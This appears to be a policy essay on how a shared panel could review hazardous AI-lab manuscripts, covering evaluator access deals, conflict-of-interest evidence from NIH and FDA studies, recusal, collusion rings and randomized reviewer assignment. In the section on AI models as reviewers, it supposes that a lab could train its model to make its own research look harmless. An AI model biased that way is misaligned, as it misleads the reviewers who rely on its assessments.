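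In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations asked that evaluators keep editorial control, have no other significant business with the company they evaluate, and have funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic seem hard to reconcile with the ban on other significant business.

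EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices. METR's first assessment under the new approach took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and involved about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is 1,100 hours, which is about half of what the illustrative panel spends on all its manuscripts in a year and far more than its twelve hours per reviewer.

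Anthropic's terms for reviewers have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was written under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though it made no redactions. In the November assessment, Anthropic could remove only non-public information, and METR could say whether its findings depended on what was removed. Hazard reviewers especially need the right to say this, since their verdict may depend on a method that nobody can publish.

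OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the access fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo is sending six people for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

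Gyges objected that Anthropic could throw METR out, and that METR had too few people to watch a company of that size. Both points apply to a hazard panel, although reading 60 papers takes far less work than overseeing a company. Reviewers could read manuscripts on the submitting lab's premises without working there for months, so they would have less time to grow close to its staff.

Evaluators who work inside several labs may be able to tell whether a rival already has a result, without being employed by that rival. But they would know several companies' secrets, and the labs might reasonably forbid them to use one company's information when judging another's paper.

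### What closeness to a subject does to judgment

Recruiting only people with no connection to a manuscript's subject would probably make the verdicts worse. The best evidence comes from *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), a study of about 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had previously cited the applicant's work.

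Such applicants might simply be better scientists, so Li compared applicants whose work the same number of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent members of the NIH committee. Permanent members have more influence than temporary ones. In an appendix to *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li checked that these groups of applicants were of similar quality. Any advantage for applicants cited by more permanent members would then reflect the reviewers' influence. Li measured the quality of proposals by later publications and citations, including those from research that went ahead without the grant.

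Among proposals of equal quality, each additional permanent panel member who had cited the applicant raised the chance of funding by about 2%, for example from 20% to roughly 20.4%. But these reviewers were also better at telling strong proposals from weak ones. Li estimated that excluding them from decisions would lower the quality of funded research, as measured by citations, by 2 to 3%. The published paper concludes that expertise only "weakly" outweighs bias.

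Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that evaluators instead gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field. They ran a real competition for medical research grants at a leading university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who did not know who had written them. This produced 2,130 scores. Evaluators also gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In an earlier version of the study, a one-standard-deviation rise in novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by about 4.5 percentile points.

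The two results are compatible. NIH reviewers knew whose work they were judging and could favour a line of research they admired, while the university's evaluators read anonymous proposals and had less reason for loyalty. Specialists also see more flaws in work in their own field, and Boudreau and colleagues thought this kind of limited, uneven attention explained their results better than self-interest did.

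Neither study measured danger or involved reviewers whose employers would profit from a rejection, but both suggest mistakes to watch for. A specialist may dismiss an attack because its first version is clumsy, but attacks can improve quickly. The estimated resources needed for Anthropic's lattice attack, for example, fell enormously within two weeks. A reviewer who admires a field may be too ready to clear its papers. Evaluators who mark down unfamiliar ideas may also underrate unfamiliar threats.

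Li also said in an interview with the American Economic Association that a field that looks like a club can discourage outsiders from entering it. A hazard panel staffed by friends from the same few companies could deter the water engineers and epidemiologists it most needs. The panel would do better with a small permanent staff and a long list of specialists on call. Lab researchers could then answer technical questions about a rival lab's method without deciding what happens to the paper.

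### AI models as reviewers

By late 2026 AI models could do much of the technical work of a hazard review, as they had in CIRG's review of the lattice attack. METR has removed discovering new cyber attacks from its list of things AI will probably be able to do, noting that AI systems can now do it. A panel could give a model Lab A's paper and a copy of some water-plant software to see whether the model can build a working attack. Human reviewers with twelve hours each could rarely try that.

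Models could also help estimate how soon others would find a result. The panel's staff could give a model only public papers and the general problem, and see whether it rediscovers the method. Success would be strong evidence that withholding the paper would delay others only briefly, unless the prompt was specific enough to reveal the method. Failure would be weaker evidence of a long delay, because a rival may have a better model.

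Three runs of one model should not count as three reviewers, since they will tend to miss the same things. Models may also refuse to help with dangerous work, especially as companies add safeguards. The panel would then need special access from the company that makes the model, which may be the submitting lab or its rival.

Reviewers who use a rival lab's model risk exposing the manuscript to that rival. Using the submitting lab's model is also risky, because the lab could have trained it in ways that make its research look harmless. It is safer to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the panel's own computers with no internet connection. This model may be less capable than the best private ones, but no AI company would see the manuscript. For most papers this seems the best starting point. The staff could ask the submitting lab's permission before using a stronger model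 hosted elsewhere.

Research funders have already restricted how reviewers use AI tools. In June 2023 the NIH barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, because it could not be sure where the text would go. That December, the US National Science Foundation prohibited reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it had not approved. A hazard panel needs a rule at least as strict, because a leaked manuscript could do more harm than a leaked grant proposal. The panel should also give reviewers a secure model, because a busy reviewer with no approved tool will be tempted to paste a difficult proof into a public chatbot.

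## Declaring conflicts of interest and deciding who must step aside

The panel has to decide which ties to AI companies matter, because excluding everyone with such a tie would leave very few reviewers. That decision depends partly on which verdict each tie would make a reviewer more likely to give.

### Which way each conflict pushes

If a reviewer works for Lab B and Lab A submits a paper, Lab B could gain from either verdict. If the panel withholds the paper, Lab A loses the credit, and perhaps the customers and recruits, that publication would have brought. If the panel clears it, Lab B learns the method and can use it openly, which the reviewer's confidentiality promise would otherwise prevent.

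Which gain is larger depends on the paper. Withholding a paper does not stop Lab A from using its own method, so if the paper describes a cheaper way to train models, Lab B would rather see it published. If it mainly advertises a result that Lab B already has, Lab B would rather see it withheld. The panel therefore can't correct for a rival's bias by assuming that rivals are always too harsh. Reviewers from two rival labs won't necessarily balance each other either, because both labs may want the same decision.

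| Tie | Reason to withhold | Reason to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Job at the submitting lab | Rare, unless the lab has had second thoughts | The lab usually wants its paper out |
| Job at a rival lab | The paper would bring the submitting lab prestige or customers | The rival could use the method |
| Shares or options in the submitting lab | A scandal over a dangerous paper could lower the price | An impressive paper could raise it |
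| Grant, or hope of a job | Pleasing a rival that wants the paper stopped | Pleasing the submitting lab |
| Rival research program | The paper would beat the reviewer's own work into print | The reviewer's work builds on the result |
| Public position on AI risk | The reviewer has warned of this danger | The reviewer has campaigned for openness |

Any reviewer can buy shares in a publicly traded lab such as Anthropic. Someone holding $50,000 of them would gain $8,000 if the price rose by 16%, but a single verdict will probably move a large company's price very little. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that meetings of the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve drugs had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of the companies concerned.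 The greater worry is a former employee whose options make up most of their wealth, and who therefore wants the lab to do well in general.

Reviewers' beliefs can matter as much as their financial interests. *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, a working paper on the same FDA committees, found stronger evidence linking members' votes to their expertise and ties to advocacy groups than to their financial interests. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* cites a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory are likely to resist evidence against it. But almost everyone qualified to judge AI hazards has an opinion about AI risk, and many have published it. A panel should record these positions and avoid giving a paper three reviewers who hold the same one. It should ask someone to step aside only if they have taken a public stand on the specific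 result under review.

### Whether ties change votes

The best data come from the FDA's committees, because their members declare their ties and vote in public. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one member or voting consultant declared a financial conflict at 73% of these meetings. When the committee split, members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug than members without one.

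The effect was larger, at 20%, for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, even though approval would presumably hurt the competitor. If half of the members without ties backed a drug, about 60% of those with ties to a competitor did. Lurie and colleagues suggested that a tie to any drug company may indicate a friendly attitude to the whole industry. They could use only 11 meetings to study ties to the drug's own maker, too few to find an effect in either direction.

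Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, analyzed a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members over 15 years. Members whose only ties were to the drug's maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting for it that members without ties had, where the odds are the chance of a yes vote divided by the chance of a no vote. The odds ratio was 1.16 for members tied to both the maker and its competitors, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect, and 4.97 for those who sat on advisory boards for the maker alone. If members without ties voted yes half the time, these ratios would correspond to yes votes about 60%, 54% and 83% of the time.

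The difference may be because a consultant with several clients can risk disappointing any one of them. This suggests that a hazard panel should worry more about a professor who depends on Lab A than about one with small grants from four labs. The professor with four grants may be too friendly to AI companies in general, but has little reason to favour one over another.

Other studies have not settled how much financial ties matter. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which the FDA commissioned, extended Lurie's data to 172 meetings. It again found that members with ties to competitors tended to vote against their apparent interest. Excluding every member with a tie would have changed 7 of 139 results, and six of those changes only created or broke an evenly split vote. *Conflicts of Interest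 on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak lean towards approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and a significant lean against approval under a broader one. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand), a review of 18 studies, judged the evidence on members' votes to be mixed.

The review found a much clearer pattern among members of the public who testified at the meetings, where speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in favour. Drug companies sometimes pay for speakers to attend, which probably explains part of this. If Lab A offers to introduce the panel to an independent expert who thinks its paper is harmless, the reviewers should treat that expert as a witness for Lab A.

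The studies describe how small ties affect people whose main income comes from somewhere else, so they don't show that a Lab B employee could judge Lab A fairly. Of about 950 conflicts that Ackerley and colleagues recorded, only six involved a job held by the member or their spouse, and 83% of the consulting deals were worth $10,000 or less. The FDA had also removed the members with the most serious conflicts before the votes.

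### Declaring and checking

A panel can ask reviewers to declare their interests once a year or before every manuscript. Asking each time catches new ties. The FDA does this by telling members the topic of the next meeting and having them list any related investments, grants and jobs. But the topic of a hazardous manuscript may itself be secret. A candidate who was told that Lab A had a paper on attacking water plants, and then stepped aside, would have learned something sensitive for no benefit. It is safer to collect a full declaration every year covering all five labs, and to ask before each assignment only whether anything has changed.

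The form should name each kind of tie, including unvested shares, a partner's job and talks about future employment, because ties it doesn't name can go undisclosed. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) found that at 38% of the FDA drug meetings they studied, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded. Representatives often did not disclose at the meeting that they belonged to a group funded by the drug's maker. On the FDA's form, such ties go in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the page space. If nearly every reviewer leaves a section like that blank, the panel should suspect a flaw in the form.

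The staff can take declarations on trust or check them. Trust takes little work, but it works better at the FDA, where members who leave something out can face criminal penalties. Public records are a weak check. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) describes a search of published papers for disclosures by 17 committee members with known conflicts. The search found direct financial ties for only 11, and three members had stated in print that they had none, perhaps before the conflict arose.

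A shared panel has a better source, because each of the five labs knows whom it pays. Each lab could give the panel's staff a confidential list of the reviewers who receive its grants or fees, or who hold its shares from a previous job there. A reviewer who was on a lab's list but had not declared the connection would have either been dishonest or misunderstood the questions.

### Publishing declarations

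Publishing the declarations lets outsiders spot conflicts that the staff missed, but it can also show someone trying to steal manuscripts who the reviewers are. A declaration attached to one manuscript may also reveal that the manuscript exists. A public register of everyone on the panel's list, updated once a year, avoids revealing individual manuscripts, and randomly assigning reviewers from that list would help hide who reads which paper. The fear that disclosure will deter people from serving is probably not a good reason for secrecy. When the FDA surveyed its committee members, more than three-quarters approved of disclosing more than the agency then did in each of six financial categories.

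People tend to disclose what the rules require and little else. In 2002 the FDA began asking members at meetings about specific products for the type and value of each conflict, and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that nearly everyone complied. But the rules did not require members to name the competitor, and the share of conflicts for which they did so fell from 54% to 1%. A panel should be concerned if entries in its register become vaguer each year.

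Disclosure may not make a biased person fairer. In an experiment reported in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed high. These advisers exaggerated, and they exaggerated more when the volunteers knew about the incentive, perhaps because they felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration. A reviewer who has declared a job at Lab B might likewise feel free to argue harder for what suits Lab B. The staff therefore still have to decide whether someone with a declared conflict should take part.

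A panel can also tell its reviewers about the authors' interests. RAND, a research institute, did this for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells the kind of security testing the paper recommends. RAND showed its reviewers the full list of conflicts before they started. It asked whether the study's design could favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

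*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019), a randomized trial at a medical journal, found that showing reviewers the authors' conflicts made no difference to the scores they gave. RAND says research has shown that this information sharpens reviewers' scrutiny, but the trial is evidence against that. RAND's pointed questions may do more good than the disclosure. A hazard panel could ask, for example, whether Lab A has made its attack sound weaker than it is.

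### Recusal, cooling-off and exclusion

Reviewers know their own loyalties best, but they may not want to give up an interesting paper. Anyone should be able to step aside without giving a reason, and the staff should also be able to order a recusal. The panel must then either remove the person completely or take away only their vote. The FDA sometimes lets a member with a conflict join the discussion without voting, so that the others can still draw on their knowledge. On a hazard panel, that person would still have read a competitor's secrets, so the staff should settle any recusal before they send out the manuscript.

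Very few or very many recusals are a bad sign. Lurie and colleagues studied FDA members and consultants and found that 28% of their appearances at meetings involved a declared conflict, yet the FDA hardly ever recused anyone. The opposite problem arose when a meeting on the heart risks of a diabetes drug went ahead without a cardiologist, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict.

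A cooling-off period is the time a person must wait after a job or grant ends before reviewing work that involves the organization that employed or funded them. A longer period gives loyalties more time to fade, but the reviewer's knowledge may go out of date, and two years is a long time in AI research. One year seems enough for someone who has sold their shares in the organization and has no plans to return, but the year should not start before the sale.

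Reviewers may also go easy on a lab they hope to join. The panel could make them report any talks about a job immediately and wait perhaps six months before joining a lab whose work they have judged. If reviewers regularly leave for labs whose papers they cleared, the wait is too short.

Some people have so many conflicts that recusing them case by case is pointless. A Lab B employee has a conflict on Lab B's 12 manuscripts and on the 48 from its rivals, which leaves them nothing to review. The panel might as well exclude current lab staff from voting and consult them on technical questions.

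The panel could automatically exclude outsiders whose financial interests exceed a set limit. At the time of Lurie's study, the FDA excluded anyone with more than $100,000 invested in an affected company. Fixed limits are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but they can remove the only expert on a subject. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a more flexible rule in medical research, which excludes anyone with a financial tie unless the benefits of including them outweigh the risks. Exclusion has gone too far if the remaining reviewers all come from the same few institutions.

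### Waivers when nobody else is qualified

A waiver lets someone take part despite a conflict. Refusing all waivers is simple and looks impartial, but the panel may then have nobody who understands a paper. Granting waivers freely makes the other rules meaningless. Congress tried a middle course in 2007 by limiting how many waivers the FDA could grant, but removed the limit in 2012.

The FDA may grant a waiver if the conflict is minor or if the agency needs the person's expertise badly enough. GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report from Congress's audit office, describes a waiver from January 2025. A committee member owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two companies that competed with the maker of an injection for leg pain. The FDA decided it needed the member's expertise and noted that the stock came to less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

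GAO also found that outsiders can't tell how the FDA makes such decisions. The FDA withdrew its published ten-step procedure in 2019 and had not replaced it by March 2026. Even when a hazard panel can't publish the details of a waiver, it can publish the test it applies and how many waivers it grants.

The person who decides whether a reviewer with a conflict may serve should not also be responsible for finding three reviewers on a deadline. A reasonable limit would be one waiver per manuscript, so that at least two of the three reviewers are always free of serious conflicts. The panel needs to recruit more reviewers in any field where it repeatedly grants waivers. Between June 2018 and September 2024, for instance, the FDA granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer drugs committee and none to members of nine other drug committees.

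### The rules proposed for NeurIPS

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes detailed rules for a similar panel at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. The panel would examine confidential evidence for claims that an advanced model is safe, when publishing that evidence would be risky. It would have five to seven members serving three-year terms, and would start with at most five papers per conference. The members would together spend 40 to 60 hours on each paper, somewhat more than the 36 hours the illustrative panel allows.

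Three groups could serve:

- academics with no funding from a leading AI lab in the past 24 months
- staff of national AI safety institutes
- researchers from outside evaluators that do not get most of their money from a single leading developer

The proposal's main text mentions only academics and institute staff, and an appendix adds the evaluators. Industry researchers could advise without a vote when no member has the necessary expertise.

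A member would have to step aside if they had co-written a paper with any of the authors in the past five years or had a funding relationship with the submitting organization in the past 24 months. The same would apply if they had close family employed there or owned more of its shares than they would through an ordinary index fund. Members would declare their conflicts in writing at the start of each cycle and confirm them at each assignment. They would sign confidentiality agreements and read the material in a secure system that logs access and allows no local copies.

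Suppose the five-lab panel adopted these rules, and three people offered to review Lab A's paper on water-plant software.

Okoro is a professor of control engineering whose grant from Lab B ended 30 months ago. Her husband works at Lab D, and she has signed a public letter calling for a halt to advanced AI training. She passes the conflict check because the grant ended long enough ago, the family rule covers only the submitting lab, and no rule covers public positions.

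Lindqvist left Lab B six months ago for a national AI safety institute and still owns Lab B shares. The 24-month bar on joining the panel applies only to academics, and Lab B did not submit the paper, so her old salary does not disqualify her. Her shares might, although the proposal does not specify whose shares count. If she sold them, she could vote on a competitor's paper six months after leaving Lab B.

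Tan builds AI agents at Lab C. He cannot vote, but he could advise if no member understood the paper's method. He might then see a good deal of Lab A's work.

The rules are much better at stopping a lab from influencing the review of its own work than at stopping its rivals from influencing that review. This makes sense for safety claims, where the main danger is a panel that is too lenient with the lab. But a hazard panel should apply the funding and family rules to all five labs. Okoro and Lindqvist would then both have to step aside, or one of them would need a waiver.

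Three other details would need changing. Members of the NeurIPS panel would not know who wrote a paper, so staff who do know the names would have to check for conflicts with the authors. The panel would publish the names of recused members, which could hint at who had submitted a secret paper. The confidentiality agreements have termination clauses tied to the paper's publication or rejection, but a hazard reviewer must keep a withheld paper secret long after the verdict.

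### Do strict rules leave only the uninformed?

The FDA's experience gives this objection some support. Cooper and Golec found that the 2007 law, which effectively excluded members with financial conflicts, sharply lowered the committees' average expertise. They also found that it led to more votes for approval, probably the opposite of what its supporters wanted. Ackerley and colleagues' 2007 study scored 124 members from 0 to 1 on their experience and publications. Those who had needed waivers averaged 0.40, and the others averaged 0.31.

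But the same study found no relationship between a member's expertise and the dollar value of their conflict. This is weak evidence, because only 32 members had waivers, but it suggests that a panel could bar people with large stakes without losing its best experts, while it would lose some of them if it barred everyone with any tie.

The researchers also looked for people who could replace 17 members with waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, whose average expertise score was 0.54. Thirty had stated in published papers that they had no conflicts, enough to fill the gaps in every field except pharmacology. Some of the 30 probably did have conflicts, since the same search had missed many among the current members. Nobody asked whether any of them wanted the job. The researchers called a committee free of conflicts "speculative". GAO concluded in an earlier review that the FDA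 might have eased its shortage by not relying on word of mouth alone to find candidates.

A hazard panel has far fewer people to choose from than the FDA, so it should be strict about large ties to a single lab and more relaxed about small ties spread over several. In the illustrative panel, 30 of the 60 qualified outsiders have financial ties to a lab. If half of those 30 have only small ties spread over several labs, the panel can recruit from 45 people instead of 30. If a third of them are available, it would have 15 reviewers instead of 10. They could do 75 of the year's 180 reviews, and the permanent staff would have to do the rest.

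## Assigning manuscripts and reaching a verdict when rivals are on the panel

If too few people are free of serious conflicts, a panel may have to let a rival lab's employee vote on a paper. It can still control which papers that person gets and how much one vote counts.

### How reviewers treat their competitors

The clearest evidence of sabotage comes from *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016), in which 144 participants drew images on a computer and chose an exhibition for each one. In every round, they scored three images by other participants from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them. Images with high scores went on display and earned money for the artist. In one version of the game, every displayed image earned a fixed sum, while in the other the successful artists shared the reward.

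In one experiment, many reviewers deliberately gave low scores to images competing with their own for the same exhibition, according to *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, an article in The Conversation by one of the researchers. Competition also made reviewers agree with one another less. Judging by ratings from 620 outsiders, reviewers in the competitive version rejected many more good images. Anonymity didn't prevent the deliberate low scoring, because reviewers only had to know that an image was competing with theirs. AI researchers will often also know which lab wrote a paper, since its methods and computing budget can reveal this.

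Some rivals will be subtler. In *Catch Me if I Can* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and Singh studied how people cheat by telling 55 students to do so in a ranking game. Each student played one of 20 contestants with values from 1 to 20, saw the values of four others, and ranked those four to try to raise their own place in the combined ranking. In the first round, half of the students whose strategy the researchers could identify reversed the true order, which gained them nothing on average. Another 37% put their closest rivals last and contestants far above or below them first. By the fourth round, 96% were using this second strategy.

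The students were following instructions, so 96% is not an estimate of how many real reviewers would cheat. But a biased reviewer evidently doesn't need to be harsh in general. Someone from Lab B could be generous about most of Lab A's papers and severe about the one that threatens Lab B's next product.

Stelmakh and colleagues also built a statistical test that checks whether reviewers' rankings help their own entries more than chance would. It detected the cheating in the fourth round 100% of the time when the researchers supplied honest rankings for comparison, but only 1% of the time when they didn't. A hazard panel could get honest comparisons for the papers it clears by having outsiders review them after publication, when there is no risk of a leak. But a volunteer who reviews five manuscripts a year would take a long time to produce enough verdicts to test.

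### Reviewers who trade favours

Rivals can also agree to help each other. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report of a collusion ring in one branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. Reviewers and authors there had agreed to tell the organizers that they wanted to review each other's papers, which is known as bidding, and then pushed for those papers' acceptance.

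More recently, reviewers have been recruiting strangers as partners. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, describe public posts on WhatsApp, Telegram and X that offer to trade high scores. In their simulated conference, a deal between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. The deals pushed out 70 honest papers but hardly changed the average quality of accepted work, so the organizers' summary statistics would have looked normal.

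*On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) concluded that organizers can't detect these rings effectively from bids and authorship records alone. *Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (2026) is more hopeful. It looks for groups whose reviews change the outcomes, and suggests keeping suspected members away from related borderline papers. The method should work better with records from several conferences, though, and a panel with 60 manuscripts a year will have very few.

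Xing and Brian argue that these deals survive because authors see their own reviews and new deadlines arrive every few months, so anyone who breaks a promise loses future partners. Otherwise, a reviewer would in theory have no reason to keep the promise, since praising a partner's paper takes effort, risks punishment and does nothing for the reviewer's own paper, which depends on what the partner writes. Five labs that each submit 12 papers a year could enforce a bargain even more easily. If Lab B and Lab C agreed to clear each other's work, each could soon tell whether the other had done so. A panel can make this much harder by never telling a lab who reviewed its paper or how they voted.

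### Partitioning and why it suits conferences

*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) surveys ways to discourage cheating when the competitors for a prize also decide who wins it. Partitioning does this by ensuring that reviewers never judge work that competes with their own. Suppose a conference will accept 20 of 100 papers, each with one author who also reviews.

1. The organizers split the authors at random into two groups of 50, and each paper goes into its author's group.
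2. Each group reviews only the other group's papers.
3. The conference accepts the best ten papers from each group.

An author in the first group can influence only which of the second group's papers win that group's ten places. Their own paper is competing for the first group's ten places, so they gain nothing by marking down a paper in the second group.

The method has drawbacks. One group may contain 13 of the best 20 papers, and the best reviewer for a paper may be in the wrong group. Co-authors also have to be in the same group, which is awkward in a field where shared papers connect almost everyone. Dhull, Jecmen and colleagues developed methods in *A Computational Method to Address Strategic Behavior in Peer Review* for conferences and grant competitions, where the number of winners is fixed and many authors also review.

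A hazard panel can approve any number of papers, so withholding Lab A's paper doesn't free a place for Lab B's. Lab B gains in the market instead. If the panel put Labs A and B in one group and Labs C, D and E in another, and each group reviewed the other's papers, Lab C would review Lab A's papers while still competing with it for customers. Only recusing every rival would remove the motive to block a competitor's paper. A panel should also never set a quota of papers to withhold each year, because that would give every lab a new reason to condemn the others' work.

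A panel can still borrow part of the idea by stopping a lab's employees from reviewing papers on a subject while the lab's own paper on that subject is under review. It could also forbid two labs from reviewing each other in the same quarter, though Xing and Brian point out that three parties can get around a ban on direct swaps. For example, Lab B could clear Lab C's paper, Lab C could clear Lab D's, and Lab D could clear Lab B's.

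### Randomized assignment

Randomized assignment limits a rival's chance to act on their motive, though it doesn't remove the motive. Conferences usually use a program to find the best overall match between reviewers and papers, and a reviewer who knows how it works can exploit it. In a simulation by Jecmen and colleagues, the reviewer who was the eighth-best match for a paper never got it without bidding, but always got it by bidding for that paper and against every other. A hazard panel should not take bids, because reviewers would have to see a list of secret manuscripts. Even without bids, reviewers could exaggerate their expertise to get a particular paper.

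The remedy is an assignment cap, the highest probability with which any one reviewer may be given a particular manuscript. Let $r$ stand for a reviewer and $p$ for a paper. $S_{rp}$ is a score for how well the reviewer's expertise matches the paper, and $F_{rp}$ is the probability that this reviewer gets it. Each reviewer can take at most $k$ papers, each paper needs exactly $\ell$ reviewers, and the cap is $q$. The program chooses the probabilities that solve

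$$\max_F \sum_r \sum_p S_{rp}F_{rp}$$

subject to

$$0\le F_{rp}\le q \quad \text{for every } r \text{ and } p,$$

$$\sum_p F_{rp}\le k \quad \text{for every } r, \qquad \sum_r F_{rp}=\ell \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The first expression is the expected total match between reviewers and papers. The constraints keep every probability at or below the cap, keep each reviewer within their workload limit, and give each paper the required number of reviewers. The cap can differ between reviewer-paper pairs, so a panel could set a lower cap for a rival's employee than for its own staff.

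The program then draws an actual assignment, choosing the pairs jointly because separate draws could leave a paper with five reviewers or none. Suppose one reviewer has a 70% chance of getting the first paper and a 30% chance of getting the second, and another reviewer has the reverse. The program gives both reviewers their likelier papers with probability 0.7 and swaps the papers with probability 0.3, so every pair keeps its intended chance and each paper gets exactly one reviewer. In a larger problem, the program finds a loop of linked reviewers and papers and makes a similar random adjustment. Each adjustment turns at least one fractional probability into 0 or 1, and the program repeats this until no fractions are left.

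Jecmen and colleagues tested the method on data reconstructed from ICLR 2018, an AI conference, with 2,435 reviewers and 911 papers. Capping each reviewer's chance of being assigned a given paper at 50% lost 9.2% of the best possible match quality. The loss grew gradually as they lowered the cap from 100%, which is equivalent to no cap. At 10%, a small conference with 24 reviewers had no valid assignment, because giving each paper three reviewers under that cap requires at least 30 reviewers. Xing and Brian report a measured loss of 5 to 15% of match quality from randomizing. The ICLR match scores were based on comparing each paper's text with the reviewers' earlier work, so a 9% loss in match quality does not necessarily make the reviews 9% worse.

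### What a cap does to a pool of ten

Each of the illustrative panel's manuscripts needs three reviewers, so the pool members' chances of being assigned to it must add up to 3. If nobody's chance may exceed $q$, the panel needs at least $3/q$ eligible people. A cap of 0.25 requires $3/0.25=12$ people, and with ten volunteers the cap can't be lower than 0.3.

Even 0.3 is too low in practice, because everyone would need exactly the same 30% chance of being assigned each paper. The program could not favour experts, so its assignments would be no better than a random draw. With two specialists in each of five fields, a random draw would assign neither relevant specialist to Lab A's water-plant paper 47% of the time. Each volunteer would also have to read 18 manuscripts a year, when they have time for five.

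A cap of 0.5 lets the program give each of the two specialists a 50% chance. A version of the method by Jecmen and colleagues can also keep reviewers from the same institution off the same paper. If the chances within a group add up to no more than 1, the program never picks two of its members, and if they add up to exactly 1, it always picks one. Treating the two specialists as a group would therefore guarantee the paper one of them, and no outsider could be sure which. In the ICLR test with a cap of 0.5, this extra rule lost nothing when the groups had 15 members, and less than 1% when three groups covered nearly all the reviewers.

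The same method can limit rivals' influence. Two honest reviewers can outvote one dishonest colleague, so the staff can put all the employees of rival labs into one group and assign at most one of them to each paper. If the panel admitted lab researchers, about 37 rivals would be available for each submission, and capping each one's chance of assignment at 0.1 would spread the single seat over at least ten of them. But Lab B may not care which of its employees gets Lab A's paper, so the panel should also cap each lab's combined chance, at 25% if four rival labs share the seat. Lab B's employees would then review about three of Lab A's 12 papers a year.

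A large conference gets some protection from its size, because two colluders rarely get each other's papers by chance. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026), which simulated pools of 50 to 10,000 people, found that bidding removes this protection. Even without bidding, a panel of ten has little protection. If manuscripts were assigned purely at random, two colluding volunteers would both be assigned to one manuscript in 15, or about four a year.

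### How many votes it should take to withhold

The voting rule determines what a rival can do once assigned a paper. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an honest reviewer has a 60% chance of spotting a real hazard. Suppose also that they have a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless paper, and that all three reviewers vote independently. The table compares three honest reviewers with two honest reviewers and a rival who always votes as their employer wants.

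| Rule | Harmless paper stopped, all honest | Harmless paper stopped, one rival trying to block it | Dangerous paper published, all honest | Dangerous paper published, one rival trying to release it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority decides | 3% | 19% | 35% | 64% |
| Unanimity to withhold | 0.1% | 1% | 78% | 100% |
| Any one reviewer may delay | 27% | 100% | 6% | 16% |

Requiring a unanimous vote to withhold a paper protects labs from malicious objections, but it lets a single rival who wants to use a method force its release. Letting any one reviewer delay a paper catches most hazards, but it also lets any rival slow a competitor down. Majority voting makes it harder for one rival to force either a release or a delay, but it would publish about a third of the dangerous papers even if every reviewer were honest, because often only one reviewer notices the problem.

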